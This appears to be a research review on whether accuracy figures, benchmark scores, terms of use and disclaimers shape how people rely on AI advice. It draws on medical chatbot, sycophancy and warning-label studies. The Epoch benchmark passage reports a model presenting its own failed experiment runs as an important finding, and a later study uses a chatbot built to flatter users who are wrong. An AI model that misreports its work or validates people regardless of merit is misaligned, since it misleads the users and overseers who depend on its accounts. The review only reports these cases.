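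Anyone who had copied the system every time would have scored 70%. He and colleagues suspect that people didn't because they overestimated their own ability. Someone who believes they are right 80% of the time has no reason to defer to a system they know is right 75% of the time. On the hardest application, only 16% of participants gave the right answer, and two-thirds of the mistakes came from rejecting correct advice.

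This null result fits the speed-dating experiments, in which people who read an accuracy figure of 60% or 70% behaved much like people who read no figure. People may already expect an AI system to be about that accurate, so the number would give them no reason to change their behaviour. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which studied how to teach people to recognise deceptive writing with a model's help, also found that an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust.

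Users' prior expectations can still affect how much they rely on advice when they are told how accurate it is. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021) gave 436 people advice on one of four tasks and told them all that it was 80% accurate. The advice was the same for everyone, but half believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from a person. People identifying the period of a painting adjusted their answers 52% of the time with "AI" advice and 46% with "human" advice. For people spotting sarcasm, the figures were 34% and 40%. These differences matched most participants' expectations that AI would be better at judging paintings and people would be better at recognising sarcasm, even though the stated accuracy was the same for both sources.

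### Disclosing that an adviser is poor

If accuracy figures change reliance by correcting expectations, they should matter most when a system is much worse than people assume. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, using transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants read five transcripts and earned money for picking the honest contestant. They then saw an AI adviser's choice for each transcript and could switch to it.

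The researchers built three advisers from right and wrong guesses by OpenAI's GPT-4. The advisers were right 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Only some participants knew their adviser's accuracy.

People who didn't know their adviser was 20% accurate did significantly worse after seeing its advice than they had alone. Those who knew relied on it less and avoided that loss. The 60% adviser improved people's scores whether or not they knew its accuracy, while the 40% adviser didn't help either group. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how good they thought the AI was, and concluded that people followed the weaker advisers too much because they expected them to be better.

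Disclosing the accuracy figure stopped the bad adviser from doing harm, but the participants who saw the figure did not use it to benefit from the advice. If an adviser is right only 20% of the time, each of the two contestants it rejects has on average a 40% chance of being the honest one, so the best response is to rule out the contestant it chooses.

The researchers created the "20%" adviser by picking four transcripts that GPT-4 had got wrong and one that it had got right, not by using worse software. Those transcripts were also hard for people, who scored below chance on them without help. Choosing the transcripts this way also made the disclosed figure unusually relevant, because it described the same five transcripts that participants were judging. Disclosure helped most when the accuracy figure was very low, but a company is unlikely to advertise such a figure for its product.

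An accuracy figure can also correct an opinion that is too low. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people searched 200 pictures for a camouflaged soldier with an adviser's help. Those who then learned how many mistakes the adviser had made rated it more favourably than those who did not. This may be because people tend to remember errors better than successes.

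### Formats for reliability figures

Du and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, thought that earlier studies of reliability figures had conflicting results partly because researchers had calculated the figures in different ways. For a system that raises an alarm, there are three common formats:

- The overall success rate is the share of all cases that the system gets right.
- The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off the alarm. Its counterpart, the correct rejection rate, is the share of harmless cases in which there is no alarm.
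- The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real. Its counterpart, the negative predictive value, is the share of silences that are safe.

People easily confuse the hit rate (the share of threats that trigger an alarm) with the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are real), but the two can differ widely. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly passes 95% of harmless bags, when 1% of bags contain a threat. Out of 10,000 bags, the scanner catches 95 of the 100 that contain a threat and raises false alarms for 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real.

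Positive predictive value = 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

A guard who has just heard the alarm needs the 16% figure. If he knows only the hit rate, he has to find out how common threats are and then apply Bayes' rule, which few people can do in their heads.

In one experiment, 60 people used a joystick to keep a group of simulated drones level while looking for threats in the drones' photographs. An imperfect detector warned them of danger. They could check the photographs themselves, but had to neglect the flying to do it. People who knew the detector's predictive values or its overall success rate relied on it more appropriately, and scored higher, than people who knew its hit and correct rejection rates. All three formats described the detector truthfully, so a company can follow the rules on accuracy and still choose a figure that leads customers to rely on its product less appropriately.

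Predictive values also have a drawback because they change with the setting. If half the bags contained threats, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be real. A company that sells a skin-cancer app would therefore have to say whom its predictive value applies to, since the same number can't hold for both patients in a cancer clinic and anyone with a phone.

### Exam scores and real patients

An exam score is also an accuracy figure, and it usually comes from testing the AI system on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether such scores hold up when members of the public use the AI. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, had to say what might be wrong and choose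 what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

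Some of the loss happened during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the chats, depending on the model. In a sample of 30 chats, 16 began with a message that left out important details. Patients may not know which symptoms matter, whereas an exam question includes all the facts needed to answer it. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

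People also missed correct answers when choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions people listed as their answers, 39% were right. They were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions, so relying on the chatbot more would not have solved the problem.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. The researchers then replaced the human participants with AI models playing patients, which named a relevant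 condition 61% of the time. The simulated results didn't predict the human ones well either.

Participants took part between August and October 2024, and today's models are much more capable, so the gap may have changed in size. A model that asks better questions could close some of it, but a higher exam score would not show that it had. The trial tested whether the credential is informative, so it leaves open whether advertising an exam pass makes people follow a chatbot's advice.

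### Benchmark ranks and real work

There is a similar gap between current models' benchmark rankings and how well they do a job. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it expects of its staff. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of the six met those standards, not even the two named in the title, which ranked highest on Epoch's benchmark index.

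In a round that Epoch published in October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This score is easy to misread because, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, it is the share of the grading criteria that a model's work met, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment with such a tight limit on response length that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues think that models do better on benchmarks than on real work partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and partly because developers sometimes train models for the test.

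Epoch's tasks are a narrow sample, though. The October round had only 11, all from one research organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields including law, finance and chip design. The researchers ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. So even on a broader test, first place is a poor guide to how well a model does a particular kind of work.

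Some benchmarks are also flawed. In October 2026, Epoch examined eight, verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked enough information to assess the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A customer who sees a benchmark score in an advertisement is unlikely to be able to tell whether the benchmark is sound.

### When a number helps

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every answer, so it can't help a user tell which answers are right. It can help her decide whether to defer to the system when she has no other way to judge, but she needs to know both the system's success rate on questions like hers and her own. The people judging loan applicants were right about half the time, so they should have deferred to a system that was right 70% of the time. The game-show participants were right to ignore an adviser that did worse than guessing.

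Companies rarely publish how well people do without the product, and people are bad at estimating it. The speed-dating participants saw their own score beside the model's, and they seem to have used the comparison sensibly. For a medical chatbot, the equivalent comparison is between how often people reach the right decision with it and how often similar people do so without it. Bean and colleagues measured both, and the result was much less favorable than the exam score.

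A number is merely persuasive when it raises reliance regardless of how good the advice is. In the second speed-dating experiment, the 90% figure initially raised reliance on both the perfect model and the one that was right 55% of the time.

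## Do users see the warnings at all?

Hardly anyone reads the warnings in a product's terms of use, and people soon stop noticing a warning they see every day. Few chatbot answers now include a disclaimer that the chatbot is not a doctor, although many still tell people to see one. If users don't take in a disclaimer, it can't counteract the effect of a title or an accuracy figure.

### From warning to action

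To change what someone does, a warning has to appear in front of her, and she has to notice, understand, believe and act on it. The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues built this sequence into the communication–human information processing (C-HIP) model, which safety researchers use to work out where a warning fails. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C-HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* describes a model that starts with a source sending a message through a channel, such as a printed label. The receiver has to switch her attention to the message and keep it there long enough to take the information in. The remaining stages are comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behaviour.

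Since a person reaches each stage only by getting through the one before, the chance that a warning works is a product:

P(works) = P(delivered) × P(noticed) × P(understood) × P(believed) × P(acted on)

Each probability applies only to people who passed the earlier stages. If all five were 90%, the warning would work on about 59% of people. The table compares the same disclaimer in two places. The figures are invented, except for the 0.2% of people who open the terms, which comes from a study of software shoppers.

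| Stage | Fixed line near the text box | Clause in the terms of use |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 100% | 0.2% |
| Noticed | 30% | 20% |
| Understood | 80% | 80% |
| Believed | 60% | 60% |
| Acted on | 50% | 50% |
| All five | 7.2% | about 0.01% |

Rewording the fixed line so that everyone understood it would raise the total from 7.2% to 9%, while getting everyone to notice it would raise the total to 24%. Rewording the clause could not raise its total above 0.2%, because the total can't exceed the percentage at the weakest stage.

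People are more likely to look for warnings on products they think are dangerous, so a reassuring title could make users less likely to notice the disclaimer.

### Who reads the terms

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

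Even that share is probably too high, because Bakos and colleagues counted anyone who spent more than a second on the licence page as a reader. Their 2009 working paper used browsing records from January 2007. They tried definitions of a shopper ranging from someone who had viewed two pages to someone who had begun to pay, and the result hardly changed. However, they left out companies that made buyers accept the licence at checkout, so the study shows that few people go looking for terms but doesn't measure how many read terms that a company puts in front of them.

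Bakos and colleagues tested what economists call the informed minority argument, which holds that if enough careful buyers read the terms and walk away from bad ones, sellers will improve the terms for everybody. In one well-known worked example, a third of buyers had to be informed for this to happen. They estimated in the working paper that if one buyer in 500 read the terms, a seller would do better to lose all of those readers than to add a single benefit such as maintenance and support.

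Shoppers opened the licences of small companies and free software more often than those of large, established sellers, perhaps because they trusted a familiar name to be fair. If the same is true of AI products, people are least likely to read the terms of the companies whose assistants have the most users.

Showing users the terms on screen does not ensure that they read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) had 543 undergraduates sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could skip its privacy policy, and 74% did. They could not skip the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed to them. Almost all the students (98%) missed clauses that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed NameDrop to share their data with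 employers and the US National Security Agency.

The average overstates how long most of the students spent reading. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports that their median time was 14 seconds, which is enough to read about sixty words. In that follow-up, 500 Americans aged 50 or over signed up for NameDrop, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ".

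Some participants may have read the clause and taken it for a joke, so accepting it is weaker evidence of not reading than failing to notice it. They also believed they were reviewing a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, which gave them little reason to read carefully. But a person who opens a free chatbot account to ask about a parking fine has little more reason to do so.

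Length seems to matter a great deal. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment by Steinfeld in which people who were shown a 451-word privacy statement without having to click a link spent nearly a minute on it, about half the time they needed to read it properly. The NameDrop students spent only about a twentieth of the time they needed. A company that wanted people to read a disclaimer could do much better with a paragraph on the sign-up page than with a clause in the terms.

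### The case against mandatory disclosure

Low readership is one of several reasons mandatory disclosures fail, according to *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* by the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010). They looked at laws that make lenders, doctors, sellers and the police give people standard information before a decision. They concluded that such laws chronically fail and were bound to, because success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it faithfully, and people have to read, understand and use it. The same multiplication applies as in the table, with extra stages before the warning reaches the user.

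Each new disclosure also takes some attention from the rest. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, repeats their count of 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider think it does harm because it gives lawmakers an easy substitute for rules that would protect people better.

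The critique is about information that the law requires, whereas companies often write AI disclaimers to protect themselves legally. It applies more directly to proposals that would force AI companies to warn people.

The best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is by Richard Craswell, a Stanford law professor who agrees with roughly 85% of what they wrote. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013), he objects that they never set a standard for success, and without one nobody can show that a disclosure has failed. He also points out that disclosure can both help people choose among existing products (a "static" aim) and push sellers to make better ones (a "dynamic" aim). His examples include restaurant grades and fuel-economy ratings for cars. A restaurant owner who fears a bad grade in the window has a reason to clean the kitchen, which benefits even diners who never look at grades.

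This is a good defence of disclosure but not of the usual AI disclaimer. "Can make mistakes" is true of every chatbot, so no company can get rid of the line by improving its product or use it to look better than a rival. A published error rate for medical questions might push companies to improve, if journalists or large customers compared the figures. When people mocked the Copilot terms, Microsoft promised to change the wording, whereas Craswell's argument is about improving the product.

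Bubb raises a different objection, that disclosure can work on people who don't study it. He cites research in which posting calorie counts at Starbucks cut average calories per purchase by 6%, although a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the counts. The posted numbers may simply have made people think about calories. A warning can apparently affect behaviour even if people don't fully understand it.

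Graphic pictures on cigarette packets, however, tend to raise everyone's estimate of the danger. Using survey data, Bubb calculated that only 41.5% of smokers underestimated their chance of dying from a smoking-related illness, so the pictures would make the beliefs of the other 58.5% less accurate. He accepts that loss of accuracy where the aim is to stop people smoking. An equally alarming label on a chatbot would probably make users doubt its advice in general and reject good advice along with bad.

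### Habituation

People rarely see the warnings in the terms of use, but they see the one beside a chatbot's text box so often that they may stop noticing it. Psychologists call this habituation, and computer security researchers have studied it for years because users click through so many warnings.

Users can start to tune out a warning after seeing it once or twice. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply on the second viewing. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

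*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) showed that behaviour changes as well. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students were supposed to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They had passed a quiz on these four permissions and been warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

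The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At the start, they refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused only 55%, while those whose warning kept changing in appearance, sometimes with animation, still refused 76%. In a separate experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, the same researchers found that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over a working week.

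A fixed line such as "can make mistakes" is probably easier to ignore than any of these warnings. The students had to respond to each warning before they could get the app, whereas a chatbot user can keep typing without responding to the line. The warnings were also worth reading, because the permissions differed from app to app and about a third of the warnings listed a risky one. The chatbot's line never changes, and someone who asks ten questions a day will encounter it more than 3,000 times a year.

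Users may overlook warnings even in a new product, because people can tune out a warning they have never seen if it resembles familiar notifications, according to *When information security depends on font size*. They also might not notice if the company changed the text to something more useful. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw a rapid series of identical messages, and only 14% noticed at once when the content changed.

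A user who no longer looks at the disclaimer may still know that chatbots make mistakes, but she loses the reminder when she is about to copy down a dose. The security experiments can't show how fast people tune out a chatbot's disclaimer, since nobody in them was taking advice from an AI system. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021) called for long-term studies of how people's reactions to such warnings change. Varying the disclaimer's appearance would probably slow the loss of attention, as it did for the students.

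### Do chatbots still warn people?

A warning inside the answer can vary with the question, so people might take longer to start ignoring it. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested whether models released between 2022 and 2025 still included one. They asked the models 500 health questions based on what people search for online, and also asked about 1,500 images, 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They submitted each question and image three times and counted the answers that included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

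The share of answers to health questions with such a disclaimer fell every year:

| Models from | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is an unreliable baseline. That model put a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety, where a mistake can poison someone. Of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

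For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of the chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, which puts the average of the four 2025 models at roughly 10%. That would still be a decline, but Google was a clear exception.

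Models that diagnosed the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. Accuracy rose and disclaimers fell over the same years, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, even if a better model needs less of a warning. The researchers couldn't see how companies had trained the models. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human–AI interaction at MIT, suggested that companies had a commercial motive, because without disclaimers people worry less about false advice and use the product more. Companies may also have decided that the standard disclaimer annoyed users and didn't help them.

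A second study seems to contradict the first. In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave each of four models the same 227 real messages that patients had written to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 answers, 97% told the patient to see a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. Fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

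Reis and colleagues included any advice to see a doctor in their count, while Sharma and colleagues deliberately left it out. Grok 3, which was in both studies, never disclaimed medical expertise in Sharma's test, yet 89% of its answers in Reis's test contained a plain or urgent referral. The questions also differed. A patient who describes an undiagnosed pain is more likely to need a doctor than someone who searches for a drug interaction.

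A referral tells people what to do next but, unlike a disclaimer, doesn't tell them that the answer may be wrong. Someone with chest pain who goes to hospital because a chatbot said to is relying on the chatbot. Referrals can also become routine. Three of the four models recommended a doctor in most cases that the researchers had rated low in urgency, where online advice would have been enough at first. Urgent referrals were more informative, since only 4% to 10% of them, depending on the model, went to patients with low-urgency problems.

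Other tests have found very different rates of disclaimers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, although Sharma and colleagues found almost none in the later versions of GPT-4o. The wording of the request can make a large difference. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, a study of questions about Kawasaki disease, about 70% of answers included a caution or referral under one style of prompt. Under another style, only 20% of Gemini 1.5's answers and 1.3% of GPT-4o's included one.

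Newer models may be especially likely to leave out warnings when they answer questions about images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave no disclaimers with images, though each model answered only five image questions.

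Given this spread, "about 1%" is a poor estimate of how often medical answers come with any kind of warning. Sharma's trend is more convincing than the level, because the researchers applied one definition to every generation of models. The explicit statement "I am not a doctor" seems to have become less common. Both Sharma and Reis sent their questions through the programming interface, so their figures leave out any warning a company displays around the answer, such as Copilot's fixed line or a notice beside an AI summary in a search engine.

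Sharma and colleagues want to require a disclaimer in every medical answer, which is the kind of rule that Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect to fail. Sharma and colleagues also want the wording to match the seriousness of the case, which would help with habituation if models could do it well. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they can. Across ten invented eye emergencies, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that could have harmed the patient, so a reader would have learned almost nothing from the disclaimers about which cases needed a second opinion.

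## Do warnings that users see change what they do?

When users see a warning, it changes what they do a little at best, and often too little for researchers to detect. In some experiments, people who had read a warning followed fewer wrong recommendations. Most of these experiments were small and used tasks where people could check the answer themselves, and the clearest effect shrank when the same researchers repeated the experiment. A warning can also lower people's opinion of a chatbot while they continue to accept its views.

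### A chatbot that always takes the user's side

The largest experiment concerned flattery rather than factual errors. Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it agrees with users and praises them even when they are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,610 people who talked to such a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives, such as having excluded someone. The chatbot ran on a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, and the researchers instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

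Three of the four groups had a banner above the chat for the whole conversation. The first banner was "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second stated that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged how far they had been in the right, and rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened".

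The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that recent legislative proposals on social uses of AI focus on this kind of notice. The two banners about flattery slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. With the second banner, moral trust in the chatbot fell by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. If one person from each group were picked at random, the one who had seen the banner would report lower moral trust about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect. People also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again.

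Neither the second nor the third banner reliably changed people's belief that they had been in the right or their intention to repair the conflict. The belief fell by 0.08 standard deviations with the second banner and 0.09 with the third. The intention rose by 0.06 standard deviations with the second and fell by 0.01 with the third, and chance could explain all four differences.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were right, the 95% confidence intervals include reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a worthwhile effect remains possible, though even the largest reductions in those intervals are small. The drop of 0.09 in that belief is also very close to the drop of 0.11 in performance trust, although only the second was statistically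 significant.

Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so the results can't show what share of its influence the banners removed. The researchers also measured intentions and did not follow up to see who apologised.

### Why the banners might have failed

One of three possible reasons Ibrahim and colleagues offer is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works through their feelings. The data give this some support, because people felt just as understood, validated and cared for with the banners as without them. The researchers also cite earlier findings that flattery from humans influences people even when they can tell it is insincere.

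Alternatively, people may believe the warning but think it applies to somebody else, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The wording of the banners may have made this easy, since they warned of agreement "even when you are wrong". Someone who is sure she was right to leave her cousin off the guest list has no reason to see the chatbot's agreement as a fault.

The third suggestion is that a label gives people a false sense of understanding the system, which makes them more willing to rely on it. This is the weakest of the three because the experiment did not measure whether people felt they understood the system, and the banners lowered trust, whereas greater confidence in the system would be expected to raise it.

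### A tutor that told students to check its answers

An earlier classroom study, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, had a more hopeful result. Students on a database course at a Canadian university used a chatbot tutor in spring 2024, and 199 completed the assignment. The tutor ran on GPT-4, which is no longer a current model. For half the students, it ended its answers with a reminder such as "Remember to verify this information for your specific problem". Students answered the first question alone, then talked to the tutor and could revise their answer.

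The tutor was bad at this question. Students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they used it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Marks fell by 0.05 for students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 for the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminders also changed slightly fewer parts of their answers (1.04 on average, against 1.26), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

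Bo and colleagues write that the disclaimers made students rely less on the bad advice. Their evidence does not fully support this claim, though the study may have been too small to show a clear effect. The difference in marks was about 0.27 standard deviations, larger than any effect of the banners on flattery, but the flattery experiment had thirteen times as many participants.

Even if the effect was real, it would not show that students became better at spotting errors. The tutor misled them more often than it helped on this question, so students who simply trusted it less would also have scored better. Students who saw the reminders wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which is a hint that they paid closer attention. They may have been explaining their own reasoning or questioning the tutor's.

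A disclaimer leaves the checking to users, but some students did not want to check the tutor's answers themselves. They asked for citations to the textbook or answers tied to the course material, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility.

### Better judgement or general doubt?

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer on both right and wrong advice, with 400 people recruited online. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, and earned a small bonus for being right. The researchers chose advice that was good about as often as it was bad.

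One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw highlights on words that the model had been less certain about. A fourth got the reasoning but had to work out for themselves which answer it supported.

The table shows what happened on the LSAT questions when the advice differed from a participant's first answer. The last column is the gap between the rates of following right and wrong advice.

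| | Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 34% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 29% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 48% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left implicit | 42% | 37% | 21 points |

All three interventions reduced over-reliance. The disclaimer reduced it least, but it was the only one that didn't also increase under-reliance. It was also the only one that significantly improved the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, which is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. That ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

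This is the best evidence that an ordinary disclaimer can improve judgement, but it's fragile. The LSAT task had only two questions. Across both tasks, the researchers compared the disclaimer with plain advice twelve times. Two of those comparisons were significant, with no correction for the number of tests. The disclaimer also did not significantly change how many LSAT questions people got right in the end.

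In the jar task, the same disclaimer mostly made people more doubtful of the advice in general. People who saw it moved less towards the advice overall. If reliance means moving more than halfway to the advice, the share of people who relied on it fell from 80% to 74% for good advice and from 61% to 53% for bad advice, so the gap hardly changed. The participants who had to finish the calculation themselves did worst, relying on good and bad advice equally often (45% of the time).

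Whether a warning prevents more mistakes than it causes depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose people disagree with the system on 100 questions and half its advice is wrong, as in this experiment. At the rates in the table, highlighting words would prevent nine cases of over-reliance and cause seven of under-reliance. If only five of the 100 pieces of advice were wrong and people reacted in the same way, highlighting would prevent about one case of over-reliance and cause 13 of under-reliance. Newer models are right more often than GPT-4o was, so an intervention that only makes users more doubtful now does more harm than it would have in 2024.

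### Warnings about a diagnostic aid

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with a much easier task. Participants pretended to be doctors and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI system labelled each of 60 samples as positive or negative, and it mislabelled the ten samples that had one particular mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

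The first experiment, conducted in Spanish with 175 students, compared two ways of describing the system's reliability. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 17%. On the samples the system got wrong, the first group made mistakes 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%.

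Vicente and Matute found that people who read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes than people who read nothing, but only in the second half of the assisted samples. No other difference between groups was significant, including the one between "20% wrong" and "80% correct". They nevertheless conclude that companies and regulators should stress the risk of error rather than accuracy. They also cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which either description made people less willing to accept an AI system's recommendations, and it made no difference which one people read.

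The second experiment tested a general warning on 198 people recruited online. Before starting, everyone read that AI systems can help to reduce human error, and half also read that the systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". People who saw the warning made mistakes on about 17% of the samples that the system got wrong, compared with 30% for the others. After the researchers switched the system off, people who had seen no warning kept repeating its error, making mistakes on about 28% of samples of that kind, compared with 14% for those who had been warned.

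That is a large effect for two sentences that people read once. But the effect almost disappeared in the third experiment, which repeated the second with 243 people and the same warning. With the system on, people who had seen the warning made mistakes on 32% of the critical samples, compared with 35% for those who hadn't. A new control group that read the warning but worked without the system made mistakes on only 4%.

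Vicente and Matute think the warning still helped after the system was turned off, when the error rates were 15% for people who had used the system with the warning and 24% for those who had used it without. They reason that the group that saw the warning no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the system, whereas the group that used it without the warning did. But the way to test the warning is to compare the two groups that used the system, and the difference between those groups was not significant. A simple average of the two experiments suggests that the warning reduced mistakes by about eight percentage points while the system was on. That reduction would be useful, but people would have done far better without the system.

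The task also can't measure the harm of too much doubt. People could see the right answer for themselves, so a warning that made them ignore the system completely would have seemed to work perfectly. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually can't see the answer for herself, so ignoring correct advice could harm her.

### Disclaimers on science articles

Many people consult AI to learn about a subject, without making any immediate decision. *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) includes three experiments on this use, which first appeared in *Always Check Important Information!*. That title comes from the line that OpenAI displays to ChatGPT users, but the experiments did not test the line itself. Participants instead read a longer introduction to AI that writes text, which described its strengths, its limitations or just what it was. They then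 read an article that they believed AI had written, at least in part, and rated its credibility.

The first experiment, with 341 German speakers, took place in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants found articles about climate change equally credible whether they had read about the AI's strengths or its limitations. In the second, in July 2022, 409 Americans read an article about fat-shaming. Reading about the AI's limitations made them rate the author as less credible when they thought AI was the only author, but not when they thought a human had checked and revised the text. Reading about the limitations did not significantly lower their rating of the article's credibility.

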